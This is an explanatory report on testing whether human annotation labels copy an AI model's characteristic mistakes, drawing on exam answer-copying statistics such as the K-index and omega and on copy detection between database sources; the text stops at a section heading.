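# Testing whether human labels copy an AI model's mistakes

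## What the test asks

Data annotation means assigning labels to items, such as marking a comment as abusive or harmless, sorting a customer's message into a category, or choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Annotators do this for pay or as experts. Companies and researchers use the labels to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and to measure how often those models are right. But annotators can also give an item to an AI model and submit its answer, in which case their labels are no longer independent evidence about that model.

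One way to test whether human labels copy an AI model's mistakes is to compare wrong answers, as investigators do when they suspect copying between two exam candidates. The organiser of a labelling task picks a target model, the AI model whose influence on the labels is in question, and plants items on which it repeatedly gives a particular wrong answer. The organiser then counts how often annotators give that same answer. If they do so more often than unaided people would, their labels are connected with the model in some way.

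### Gold-standard labels

A gold-standard label is one that its users treat as the correct answer. It usually comes from a person. For some tasks it can hardly come from anywhere else, because the truth depends on what people think. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of toxicity and preferences between two chatbot answers.

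The plainest use of gold labels is scoring, since a model's accuracy is the share of items on which it agrees with them. Another use is correction. Researchers often let a model label a very large collection and ask people to label only a small sample of it, which then serves to estimate and remove the model's errors. As Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, point out, such methods need no assumption about how the model errs, but they do need human labels of high quality. *Prediction-powered inference* is a widely used method of this kind, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its formula for the case where a language model grades the output of other systems. In words:

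corrected share = the model's share on the large collection − the average of (model label − human label) on the human-labelled sample

Suppose a model marks 30% of 100,000 comments as abusive when only 20% are. People label 1,000 of the comments and find about 20% abusive, while the model marks 30% of the same 1,000. The formula subtracts the average difference of ten percentage points from the model's 30%, which gives an estimate close to the true 20%. If the annotators had copied the model on every comment, every difference would be zero and the estimate would stay at 30%. Because the differences would not vary, this wrong estimate would also have a narrower margin of error than the correct one. If they had copied the model on a random half of the sample, the estimate would be about 25%.

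The same thing happens wherever human labels define what counts as a model's error. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to measure the systematic error of an AI judge of ranked results. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in an AI's preferences as any departure from human preferences, so human labels copied from the AI would make the bias seem smaller. Copied errors can also spread in training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) trains a reward model (a model that scores answers by how well people would like them) on verified human "gold" data, then uses that model to help select a much larger body of data with no further human supervision.

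Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how a model's score changes when the people labelling the data have seen its suggestions. They asked crowdworkers to tag 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and vaccines, and took the majority vote of five people as the correct answer. Some workers saw tags suggested by the language model GPT-4 and others saw none. GPT-4's average F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and extra tags) was 0.47 against the unaided labels. Against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, the same GPT-4 tags scored 0.79. The task was subjective, and the suggestions may have improved some of the workers' labels, but a score that rises in this way does not measure how well the model matches independent human judgment.

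### Why overall agreement proves little

Frequent agreement with the model doesn't show that an annotator is copying it, because two labellers who are usually right will usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two independent labellers with 90% accuracy each agree on at least 81% of items by chance, while two with 50% accuracy agree on at least 25%.

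The table shows this calculation for three invented annotators. Each of the 1,000 items has one correct label and five wrong ones, and the model is right on 900. Unaided people's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong labels and are independent of the model's mistakes.

| Annotator | Both right | Same wrong label | Different wrong labels | Only one right | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
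| Works alone, 90% accurate | 810 | 2 | 8 | 180 | 812 |
| Works alone, 95% accurate | 855 | 1 | 4 | 140 | 856 |
| 90% accurate alone, copies the model on a fifth of items | 828 | 22 | 6 | 144 | 850 |

Judged by total agreement with the model, the careful person who never consulted it looks slightly more suspicious than the person who copied 200 answers. Their shared wrong labels clearly distinguish them, because the careful person has only 1 in common with the model and the copier has 22. An accurate worker has good reason to agree with the model when it is correct, but seldom has reason to make the same rare mistake.

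In this report, a *match* is an annotator's label that is exactly the same as the target model's wrong answer. It isn't enough for both to be wrong. Goel and colleagues criticise an existing similarity measure because it records only whether each labeller was right or wrong, so it rates two models as perfectly consistent when both are always wrong, even if they never give the same wrong answer.

### The null hypothesis

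A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the dull explanation that the data may or may not contradict. Here it is label independence: given the item and its correct answer, the human label carries no trace of the model's answer. Write *x* for the item, *y* for its correct answer, *L* for the annotator's label and *M* for the model's. Then the null hypothesis is

P(*L* = *l* | *x*, *y*, *M* = *m*) = P(*L* = *l* | *x*, *y*), for every *l* and *m*.

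Someone who already knows the item and the right answer learns nothing more about the annotator's label from hearing what the model answered.

The test has to condition on the item as well as the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues condition only on the correct answer in their model of crowd work, assuming that, given that answer, a worker's own considered answer is independent of the one available from an AI. This assumption fails when some items are harder than others for everybody. For example, an annotator and a model may both mislabel a convoluted sentence without either influencing the other. Egami and Shin object that the classical form of the assumption, which goes back to the statisticians Dawid and Skene, leaves no room for a shared source of error, so they also condition on features of the text, such as its difficulty.

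The formula is hard to apply to planted items. The organiser chose them because the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, so *M* hardly varies and no one can observe how *L* changes with it. The practical test therefore needs an outside baseline for how often people without the model would give that answer.

In an invented example, annotators sort messages to an online shop into six categories: delivery, billing, faulty product, return, account and other. One message reads: "The new charger works. The old one is still by my front door, because nobody came to collect it." The correct category is "return", but the target model keeps answering "faulty product". A specific wrong answer that the model repeats like this is a *characteristic error* if unaided people seldom give it. A *diagnostic item* is one that the organiser plants in the task because the model makes a characteristic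 error on it. Three quantities describe what happens on such an item.

- The comparison rate, *p*, is the probability that an unaided person produces a match. If 4 in 100 people working alone choose "faulty product", *p* is 0.04.
- The reproduction rate, *r*, is the probability that the model repeats its characteristic error when someone asks it again in the way an annotator would, for instance by pasting in the message and the six categories. If it does so 90 times in 100, *r* is 0.9.
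- The copying rate, *c*, is the share of items on which an annotator submits the model's answer. Let it be 0.3.

Such an annotator works alone on 70% of items and matches on 4% of those. On the other 30%, the annotator copies and matches on 90%. The chance of a match on the charger message is therefore 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 0.30, compared with 0.04 for someone who never copies. This holds if the decision to copy doesn't depend on the item. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of mixture a naive strategy, and think it more natural on crowdsourcing platforms than elaborate schemes in which a worker first forms a judgment and then blends it with the model's.

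On a diagnostic item, the null hypothesis is that the annotator's probability of a match is *p*, and the alternative is that it is higher.

### Four causes of dependence

An annotator can end up with the model's mistake in several ways. The most obvious is pasting the message into a chat window and submitting the answer that appears. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuum in how much participants in online studies rely on a model. Some use one for parts of a task, such as translating the instructions. Others hand the whole task to a software agent that reads the pages, clicks through them and fills in every answer.

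People may also do the work themselves but be swayed by an answer they have seen. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants first judged for themselves whether an array of twelve faces was more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it on about 33% of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs and on 0.3% of those where it matched.

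An AI's influence on people's labels can continue after they stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify pictures of fictitious tissue samples by their predominant colour, an easy task, while a simulated AI gave advice that was always wrong on samples with 60% dark cells. In their third experiment, people with the AI misclassified 32% to 35% of those samples, compared with 4% for people who worked alone. After the AI was switched off, participants who had used it without any warning about its errors still misclassified 24%, compared with 6% for those who had never had it. Participants who had received a warning misclassified 15%, which did not differ significantly from the unassisted group. Vicente and Matute's earlier article, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, reports that people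 also repeated the AI's errors on samples they had not seen before. Rilla and colleagues call after-effects of this general kind *residual spillover*. An annotator who has used a model for months may therefore reproduce its errors in good faith, even when working without it.

The remaining possibility is that people and models make the same mistakes because of a shared cause, without any contact between them. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and 46 language models short everyday scenes to complete. In one, coffee stands on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, and 79% of participants answered correctly. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% did. The models' answers also shifted with the wording, and to a moderate degree in the same direction as people's. A test that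 used the stew question to detect copying would therefore wrongly flag nearly every honest annotator. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) looks for the same kind of overlap in 3,202 school questions, by checking whether a model that errs picks the wrong option that most students pick.

A misleading text does not violate the null hypothesis, because the hypothesis takes the item as given. The text makes *p* high for that item, and a test that uses the correct *p* allows for this. But *p* may be wrong if the organiser guesses it, or measures it on people without internet access when the annotators could look things up. A false statement on a popular website might then mislead both the annotators and the model, and the test would wrongly indicate that the labels depend on the model.

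The data file records "faulty product" whether the worker pasted the model's answer, was swayed by a displayed suggestion, or had a habit from earlier use of a model. Pasting may break the worker's contract, but the employer's own software may have displayed the suggestion, and a worker with a habit acquired elsewhere has broken no rule. The distinction matters less for the labels' value as evidence about the model, since all three causes hide some of its errors. It does affect how to read *c*. If the cause is earlier use, the worker had no model answer to submit for that item, so an estimate of *c* measures influence rather than copying. Telling the causes apart takes further design, mostly in choosing the items and the comparison group.

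### Judging a dataset and judging a person

Zhang and colleagues separate two purposes for such scores, which require different amounts of evidence. Individual scores can identify unreliable labellers or people who cheat with a language model. The spread of scores across a dataset helps show how good the data are.

Suppose 200 annotators each answer five diagnostic items like the charger message, giving 1,000 answers. If all the labels are independent, about 40 answers will be matches. If the organiser finds 100, dividing the excess of 60 in 1,000 by the gap between *r* and *p* suggests that about 7% of the answers came from the model. This estimates *c* for the whole dataset, which may be all that a buyer of the data needs. It can't identify who copied, because fourteen people who copied everything would produce the same total as 200 people who each copied one answer in fourteen.

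Studdiford and Lupyan asked whether model use had affected their dataset, because participants who secretly used a model would have made people and models look more alike than they are. They checked whether their 142 participants fell into two clusters, one suspiciously close to the models, and found no evidence of this. This check could easily miss a few people who used a model occasionally.

The organiser has only five answers from each annotator and must choose a rule for when to flag someone. The *false-positive rate* is the probability that the test flags labels that are independent of the model. *Power* is the probability that it flags labels that do depend on the model. If the rule is to flag anyone with two or more matches, and answers to different items are unrelated, an independent annotator has a 1.5% chance of being flagged. Among 200 such annotators, the test would wrongly flag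 about three. The same rule has only a 47% chance of flagging an annotator who copies the model 30% of the time. Requiring at least three matches cuts the false-positive rate to about 0.06%, but it also cuts the power to 16%. No rule does well on both measures with five items, so the organiser has to plant more.

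## Matching wrong answers in examinations, 1927 to 2015

According to a BG Falcon Media article on cheating in Texas schools, the earliest known statistical test for cheating appeared in a 1927 paper by the psychologist Charles Bird. To estimate how many identical wrong answers two students would give if neither had copied, Bird drew random pairs of answer sheets from students whose total scores were close to a suspected copier's, and counted the wrong answers each pair had in common. He matched the scores because weak students make more mistakes, and so share more of them by chance.

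In one 149-question examination, the invigilator noticed four students behaving suspiciously. Random pairs of other students gave the same wrong answer to an average of 4.0 questions. The figures for the four suspects were 17, 25, 28 and 31, and three of them confessed when confronted with the evidence.

Bird's average serves the same purpose as the comparison rate *p* on a diagnostic item, because it includes the mistakes that honest students share when a question is misleading. Measuring it is laborious, since every level of ability needs its own pool of sheets. Later researchers tried to calculate the figure instead of measuring it. In 1945 Dickenson assumed that all the wrong options of a question are equally attractive, and suspected copying when a pair had more than twice the expected share of identical wrong answers. But wrong options are seldom equally attractive. If two students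 independently miss a question with four equally attractive wrong options, they choose the same one 25% of the time. If 70% of those who miss it choose one option and the rest divide evenly among the other three, the two students match 52% of the time, which is more than twice the expected figure without any copying.

### The K-index

Like Bird's method, the K-index uses real answer sheets, but it adds a probability calculation. *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees* (Holland, 1996) describes it as the measure that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, used to assess unusual agreement between two people's wrong answers. One person is the suspected copier and the other is the *source*, whose answers the suspect may have copied.

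Suppose the source got *W* questions wrong. The investigator takes all the examinees who made as many mistakes as the suspect and works out how many of the source's wrong answers they repeat on average. Dividing this average by *W* gives a rate, π. If the suspect repeats *m* of the source's wrong answers, the index is the binomial probability of repeating at least that many:

K = the sum, from *j* = *m* to *W*, of (*W* choose *j*) × π^*j* × (1 − π)^(*W* − *j*)

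For example, if the source has 20 wrong answers and comparable examinees repeat 4 of them on average, π is 0.2. A suspect who repeats 11 of them has a K of about 0.0006, meaning that about six in 10,000 honest examinees of that standard would match the source at least as closely. If few examinees made the same number of mistakes as the suspect, their average is unreliable. *Holland K Index and K Variants for Forensics*, a guide from a maker of testing software, describes two variants, K1 and K2, that smooth the averages across neighbouring groups with a straight line or a curve.

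Researchers can also derive the expected agreement from a theory of how people answer. In *A statistical test for detecting answer copying on multiple-choice tests*, Van der Linden and Sotaridona assume that examinees who don't copy either know the answer or guess. That assumption fits the charger message badly, because someone who reads it in a hurry and chooses "faulty product" doesn't know the answer but isn't guessing blindly either. The text has misled them. For items like this, it is safer to measure how often unaided people make the mistake.

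### From wrong answers to all answers

The K-index counts only matching wrong answers, so it misses a student who copies only correct ones. Meijer and Sotaridona (2001) treat this as a limitation in *Two new statistics to detect answer copying* and propose an index, S2, that also counts matching correct answers. In simulated tests of 40 and 80 questions, where copiers took 10% to 40% of their answers from someone else, S2 detected significantly more of the copying than the K-index or its K2 variant.

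Two better-known indices count every identical answer, right or wrong. Frary, Tideman and Watts (1977), in *Indices of Cheating on Multiple-Choice Tests*, wanted an index that reflects the probability that the agreement between two examinees is due to chance. Their preferred version, g2, subtracts the expected number of identical answers from the observed number and divides the difference by its standard deviation. Wollack's omega, published in 1997, has the same form. Write *X* for the number of identical answers and π*ᵢ* for the probability that the suspect, working alone, would give the source's answer to question *i*. Then

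ω = (*X* − Σπ*ᵢ*) / √(Σπ*ᵢ*(1 − π*ᵢ*))

On a test with many questions, ω roughly follows a standard normal distribution if nobody copied. Suppose two examinees give 32 identical answers on a 50-question test, where the expected number is 20 and the sum under the square root is 10. Then ω is 12 divided by 3.16, or about 3.8. Fewer than one honest pair in 10,000 would reach that value.

The difference between g2 and omega lies in how they obtain π*ᵢ*. For g2, Frary and his co-authors estimated it from examinees' total scores. Wollack used the *nominal response model*, which gives a probability for each option of each question at each level of skill. For an examinee of skill θ, the probability of choosing option *v* on question *i* is

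π*ᵢᵥ*(θ) = exp(ξ*ᵢᵥ* + λ*ᵢᵥ*θ) / Σ*ₕ* exp(ξ*ᵢₕ* + λ*ᵢₕ*θ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the question's options *h*. The intercept ξ determines how popular an option is at average skill (θ = 0), and the slope λ determines whether it becomes more or less popular as skill rises. Suppose a question has three options, all with intercepts of zero. The correct option has a slope of 1, wrong option B a slope of 0 and wrong option C a slope of −1. A skilled examinee (θ = 1) chooses the correct option 67% of the time, B 24% and C 9%. For a weak examinee (θ = −1), the figures are 9%, 24% and 67%. Both choose B equally often, but B is the more common mistake only for the skilled examinee.

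The gamma index, which Wesolowsky proposed in 2000, allows the chance of being right to vary by student, but assumes that wrong answers are spread across the options in the same proportions for every student. Skilled annotators may make different mistakes from beginners, so a comparison rate measured on beginners may not suit experts.

Omega also depends on a good estimate of the suspect's skill, which may have to come from the answers under suspicion. A weak student who copies an able neighbour then looks able too. This raises the agreement the formula predicts between them and hides part of the excess. *An Algorithm to Improve Test Answer Copying Detection Using the Omega Statistic* (2017) proposes deleting answers that look copied and estimating the skill again. In an annotation task, the organiser can avoid the problem by estimating *p* from people who worked without the model.

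### When the source is fixed

There are two ways to calculate the chance that a suspect and a source choose the same answer to a question. An *unconditional* index treats both people's answers as random. It multiplies the suspect's probability of choosing each option by the source's, then adds the products. A *conditional* index takes the source's answer as given and uses only the suspect's probability of choosing it.

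Suppose unaided people label the charger message "return" 85% of the time and "faulty product" 4% of the time, while the model answers "faulty product" 90% of the time and "return" the other 10%. The unconditional probability of agreement is 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.1, or about 0.12. The conditional probability, given that the model answered "faulty product", is 0.04. The unconditional figure is three times as large because it includes cases where the model correctly answers "return", but here the model was wrong. An organiser who used the unconditional figure would greatly underestimate how surprising a shared mistake is.

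*A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) recommends choosing between the two kinds of index according to how the copying might have happened. A conditional index is undesirable if two students may have copied from each other or worked together, because it can give different results for whether A copied from B and whether B copied from A. It is more suitable if one person supplied the answers and did not collaborate. A target model fits this second case. The organiser records its answers before the annotators see the items, so any influence must have run from the model to the annotators. For each diagnostic item, the π*ᵢ* of a conditional index is then the comparison rate *p*.

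### Why a large count is evidence of copying

All these indices flag an examinee when the number of identical answers is large. Romero and colleagues point out that nobody had shown this to be the best use of the count, and they set out to show that it was.

They begin with the distribution of the number of identical answers when nobody copied. Each question is then like the toss of a biased coin that shows "identical" with probability π*ᵢ*. If all the coins had the same bias, the number of identical answers would follow a binomial distribution. Because the bias differs from question to question, the number follows a *Poisson binomial* distribution, provided that the tosses are independent.

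The table gives this distribution for an invented test of three questions, on which the chances of an identical answer are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. It also shows how the distribution changes if the suspect copied the answer to question 1 or question 3, which makes that answer certain to be identical.

| Identical answers | Nothing copied | Question 1 copied | Question 3 copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
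| 1 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the data if copying took place, divided by their probability if it did not. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), a test that flags the data with the highest likelihood ratios has the greatest power of any test with the same false-positive rate. The ratio rises with the number of identical answers whether the suspect copied question 1 or question 3. For 0, 1, 2 and 3 identical answers, it is 0, 0.8, 3.6 and 10 if the suspect copied question 1, and 0, 1.5, 1.9 and 2 if the suspect copied question 3.

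Romero and colleagues prove that this always happens. Write *g*(*x*) for the probability of *x* identical answers on all the questions except the first. If the suspect copied the first question, a total of *x* requires *x* − 1 identical answers on the others, so its probability is *g*(*x* − 1). If the suspect copied nothing, the total can arise in two ways, and its probability is π₁*g*(*x* − 1) + (1 − π₁)*g*(*x*). Dividing one by the other gives

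likelihood ratio = 1 / (π₁ + (1 − π₁) × *g*(*x*)/*g*(*x* − 1))

In any Poisson binomial distribution, *g*(*x*)/*g*(*x* − 1) falls as *x* rises, so the denominator shrinks and the ratio grows. The proof extends to several copied questions by adding them one at a time. The order of the counts is the same whichever questions the suspect copied, so the single rule "flag if the count exceeds this number" is the most powerful against every possible set of copied questions. Statisticians call such a test *uniformly most powerful*.

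A copied exam answer is certain to be identical, whereas a model's reproduction rate *r* may be below 1. By the same algebra as in the proof, the ratio still rises with the count if copying raises the chance of an identical answer from π₁ to a higher value below 1.

The result has two limits. The first, which Romero and colleagues state, is that the π*ᵢ* must be known, whereas in practice investigators have to estimate them. The second is that their likelihood ratio uses only the total number of identical answers, so the test is the best among tests that use only that total. An investigator usually also knows which answers were identical, and can do better with that information.

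Suppose the suspect in the three-question example copies each answer with probability 0.3. The probability of an identical answer to question 1 then rises from 0.1 to 0.37, which is 3.7 times as high. For question 3 it rises from 0.5 to 0.65, only 1.3 times as high. A different answer to any question is 0.7 times as probable as without copying. If the only identical answer is on question 1, the likelihood ratio is 3.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 1.8, so copying becomes more plausible. If it is on question 3, the ratio is about 0.6 and copying becomes less plausible, even though the count is still one. Counting matches loses no information when all the items have the same *p* and *r*. When they differ, an organiser can gain power by giving more weight to matches that unaided people seldom produce.

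Omega is especially open to this objection because it counts matching right answers together with matching wrong ones. Suppose an annotator copies 30% of the time and would otherwise choose the correct label on 90% of ordinary items. On an item that the model gets right, the probability of agreement is 0.93 instead of 0.90. On an item where the model always gives the same wrong answer, one that only 4% of unaided people choose, the probability is about 0.33 instead of 0.04. About 64 agreements on correct answers would raise the likelihood ratio as much as that one shared mistake. *Catching Cheating Students* (Lin and Levitt, 2020) compared answers in a general science course at a leading university and found that identical wrong answers were a stronger sign of cheating than identical right ones.

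### False positives and power in practice

Sotaridona and Meijer (2002), in *Statistical properties of the K-index for detecting answer copying*, nevertheless found that omega detected more copying than the K-index in groups of 100 and 500 simulated examinees. All their ways of calculating the K-index kept false positives below the intended rate. One likely reason is that the K-index uses a single matching rate for all of the source's wrong answers. When the true rates differ between questions, the binomial formula overstates how much the number of matches varies by chance, so an unusual number looks less unusual than it is.

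These results don't contradict Lin and Levitt's, because an examination contains many more correct answers to share than mistakes, and some of those correct answers are surprising because the copier could not have found them alone. Surprising correct answers are less likely in annotation work, where most people can label most items correctly without help.

Romero and colleagues tested eight versions of the omega and gamma indices on real answers from twelve national examinations that Colombian fifth and ninth graders took in 2009. The examinations had 36, 48 or 54 questions, and about 45,000 to 405,000 pupils sat each one. To measure the false-positive rate, they drew 100,000 pairs of pupils who had sat the test in different rooms and so could not have copied from each other. They set each index to flag one honest pair in 1,000. The table shows the range of how many pairs each index flagged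 across the twelve examinations.

| Version | Omega, false positives per 1,000 pairs | Gamma, false positives per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, exact distribution | 0.42 to 1.22 | 0.66 to 2.15 |
| Unconditional, normal approximation | 0.23 to 0.99 | 0.41 to 1.69 |
| Conditional, exact distribution | 1.28 to 1.61 | 1.70 to 2.59 |
| Conditional, normal approximation | 0.52 to 1.07 | 0.76 to 1.53 |

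With 100,000 pairs, chance alone moves these figures by about 0.1, so the conditional omega with the normal approximation kept to its intended rate. The conditional versions with the exact distribution exceeded theirs in all twelve examinations. An exact calculation can't exceed its intended rate if the questions are independent and the probabilities used are right, so the cause is probably errors in the estimated response probabilities or dependence between questions. A test for copied labels can also flag too many people if its comparison rates are too low. The organiser of a labelling task can check for this by running the test on people who could not have used the model.

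To measure power, Romero and colleagues took the same honest pairs and replaced a random selection of one pupil's answers with the other's. They dropped the versions that produced too many false positives and compared most of the rest. The conditional omega with the normal approximation had the highest power in every examination and at every level of copying.

On a 50-question test where the chance of an identical answer is 0.4 for every question, a student who copies questions at random has to copy about 18 of them before such an index has an even chance of detecting the copying. An honest pair agrees on 20 questions on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 requires about 31 identical answers, or 11 more than average. Each copied question adds only 0.6 of an identical answer on average, because 40% of the answers would have been identical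 anyway.

As an alternative to omega's normal approximation, Van der Linden and Sotaridona (2006) derive the exact distribution of the number of identical answers under a known response model, and show how to calculate the power of the resulting test. Zopluoglu and Davenport (2012), in *The Empirical Power and Type I Error Rates*, study an index of this type, the generalised binomial test, alongside omega. According to *A Randomization P-Value Test for Detecting Copying on Multiple-Choice Exams* (2023), a more recent test keeps false positives at or below the chosen rate without a response model or any other assumption about how examinees' answers are distributed.

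### A source that makes no mistakes

By the late 1990s ETS was using a form of the K-index called the *probability of matching incorrect responses* (PMIR). Lewis and Thayer (1998), in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying*, point out that the index cannot detect copying if the source makes no mistakes, and has low power if the source makes few. They conclude that its power to detect substantial copying is quite low even when the source has a relatively large number of wrong answers.

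This is a serious problem when the source is an accurate AI model. Suppose a model labels 98% of a company's messages correctly, and an annotator copies its labels on 30% of them. A batch of 100 ordinary messages contains only two that the model gets wrong. If the organiser flags the annotator only for repeating both mistakes, and each mistake has a *p* of 0.04 and an *r* of 0.9, the power is about 9%.

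Omega counts correct answers as well, but this helps little here. In simulations, omega and the generalised binomial test both detected copying less well on easy tests. Omega also lost power when an able copier took the answers to easy questions from an able source. Annotation tasks often resemble this case, because the person and the model are both capable and would usually label the items correctly.

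Copying labels from such a model still hides some of its errors, even though nearly all the copied labels are right. If the model mislabels 20 of 1,000 messages, and the annotators copy 30% of its labels and get the rest right, about 6 of the 20 mistakes enter the gold standard. The model's measured error rate then falls from 2% to 1.4%.

Diagnostic items are a way round the difficulty. An examiner has to accept whatever mistakes the source happened to make, but the organiser of a labelling task can choose items that the model gets wrong in a characteristic way. This works only if the organiser can find enough of them. If the model makes no characteristic errors on the kind of item that the annotators label, a test of shared mistakes cannot detect copying.

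### Grounds for inquiry

An unusual number of identical answers does not by itself show that anyone copied. Romero and colleagues note that two people with similar schooling may answer alike, that some honest pairs will exceed any threshold by chance, and that the assumed response probabilities may be wrong.

The more pairs of examinees are compared, the more likely it is that some will match by chance. In a class of 30, anyone might have copied from anyone else, which gives 870 combinations of copier and source. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, a class where nobody copied will produce almost one false flag on average. With 200 examinees, there are 39,800 combinations and about 40 false flags. The problem is smaller in annotation, because checking 200 annotators against one model takes only 200 comparisons.

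Testing bodies have therefore used stricter thresholds when they search a whole group for suspicious pairs. ETS set its threshold with the Bonferroni inequality, which in its simplest form divides the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of comparisons. Wesolowsky did the same in *Detecting excessive similarity in answers on multiple choice exams*, mainly to prevent false accusations. A stricter threshold also reduces statistical power, so the test misses more real copying.

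Romero and colleagues suggest a less severe correction, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. The investigator ranks the *m* comparisons from the smallest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if nobody copied) to the largest, finds the last rank *i* at which the p-value is no greater than *i*/*m* times a chosen limit, and flags every comparison up to that rank. This keeps the expected proportion of flags that are wrong within the limit. The form that Romero and colleagues use assumes that the honest comparisons are independent of one another. They doubt that this holds in badly supervised rooms, where if one pupil has the opportunity to copy, the others do too.

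An index with a low false-positive rate can still flag as many honest people as copiers. Suppose an index flags one in 1,000 honest examinees and half of those who copied. If 20 of 10,000 examinees copied, it will flag about ten copiers and about ten honest people. To estimate the probability that a flagged person copied, an investigator also needs to know how common copying is. Bayesian methods for detecting copied data include this in the calculation.

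Other evidence can make a flag more convincing. In 1960 Saupe compared 150 pairs of answer sheets, found six suspicious pairs, and then learned from the seating plan that five of the six had sat next to each other. Lin and Levitt found strong evidence of cheating by at least 10% of the students in their science course, and it almost disappeared once the university assigned seats at random and increased supervision. In Colombia the conditional omega flagged fewer pairs where government staff supervised the examination than where schools supervised their own. In most subjects it also flagged far fewer in October, when only a third of the pupils sat the same subject at once, than in May, when all of them did. Romero and colleagues warn that pupils weren't assigned to the two dates at random and that the allocation of supervisors doesn't look random either, so other differences between the groups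 may partly explain these results.

Annotators working from home have no seating plan, and anyone with an internet connection could copy from the model. How Colombia's testing institute acts on its flags is easier to transfer. If the index marks more than 60% of the pupils in a room as suspect, the institute makes the whole room retake the test under stricter supervision. It does not use the flags to accuse individual pupils.

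## Copied false values in databases, from 2009

Database researchers have had to look for shared mistakes without the answer key that an examiner has. When a program collects facts from many websites and the sites disagree, the obvious way to decide which value is true is to take the one that most sites give. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, pointed out that this fails when sites copy from each other, because a false value gains a vote each time a site copies it. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison of such methods, describes their method as the first Bayesian model to account for copying between sources.

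In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only source 1 is correct about all five. MSR stands for Microsoft Research, UW for the University of Washington, and UWisc for the University of Wisconsin.

| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
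| 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 made a mistake while copying. A majority vote therefore gives the wrong employer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Without the two copiers, the vote would be right about Dewitt and Halevy and tied on Carey.

### The weight of a shared value

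For each pair of sources, Dong and colleagues count the facts on which the two give the same true value (*k*ₜ), the same false value (*k*𝒻), and different values (*k*𝒹). The model also needs the error rate ε, the number *n* of possible false values for each fact, and the copying rate *c*, the probability that a copier took a given value from the other source.

If the sources are independent, both are right with probability (1 − ε)². Each gives any particular false value with probability ε/*n*, so they give the same one with probability *n* × (ε/*n*)², or ε²/*n*. Otherwise they differ. If one copies from the other, then with probability *c* the two values are bound to be the same, true with probability 1 − ε and false with probability ε. With probability 1 − *c* both sources worked alone and the earlier figures apply. The probabilities become

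same true value: *c*(1 − ε) + (1 − *c*)(1 − ε)²

same false value: *c*ε + (1 − *c*)ε²/*n*

different values: (1 − *c*) × the probability that independent sources differ

Dividing each of these by its counterpart for independent sources gives the likelihood ratio, or weight, of one observation. Bayes's rule multiplies the weights together, along with the odds of dependence before anyone looked at the data. If α is the prior probability of dependence, then

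odds of dependence = α/(1 − α) × (1 − *c* + *c*/(1 − ε))^*k*ₜ × (1 − *c* + *cn*/ε)^*k*𝒻 × (1 − *c*)^*k*𝒹

The posterior probability of dependence is these odds divided by one plus the odds.

With an error rate of 0.2, a copying rate of 0.8 and three possible false values, two independent sources give the same false value on about 1.3% of facts. A copier and its source do so on about 16.3%, about 12 times as often. With ten possible false values, the first figure falls to 0.4% and the second hardly changes.

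| Observation | Three false values | Ten false values |
|---|---|---|
| Same true value | 1.2 to 1 for copying | 1.2 to 1 for copying |
| Same false value | 12.2 to 1 for copying | 40.2 to 1 for copying |
| Different values | 5 to 1 against | 5 to 1 against |

With three false values, it takes about 14 shared true values to equal the evidence from one shared mistake.

Suppose we know the researchers' real employers and give each pair of sources a 0.2 prior probability of dependence. Sources 3 and 5 share one true value and three false ones, and differ once, so the odds that one copied from the other are about 109 to 1. Sources 1 and 2 share three true values and differ twice, so the odds are about 58 to 1 against copying.

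How strongly a shared true value suggests copying depends on how accurate the sources are. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example using US state capitals, with 50 possible false values for each. If two sources are both 99% accurate, agreeing on a correct capital multiplies the odds of copying by only about 1.01. If both are 20% accurate, agreeing that Phoenix is the capital of Arizona multiplies the odds by about 5, because two such sources are seldom both right. When the less accurate pair share a false capital for New Jersey, that multiplies the odds by about 49. Annotators and AI models are usually much closer in accuracy to the 99% pair.

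### Working without an answer key

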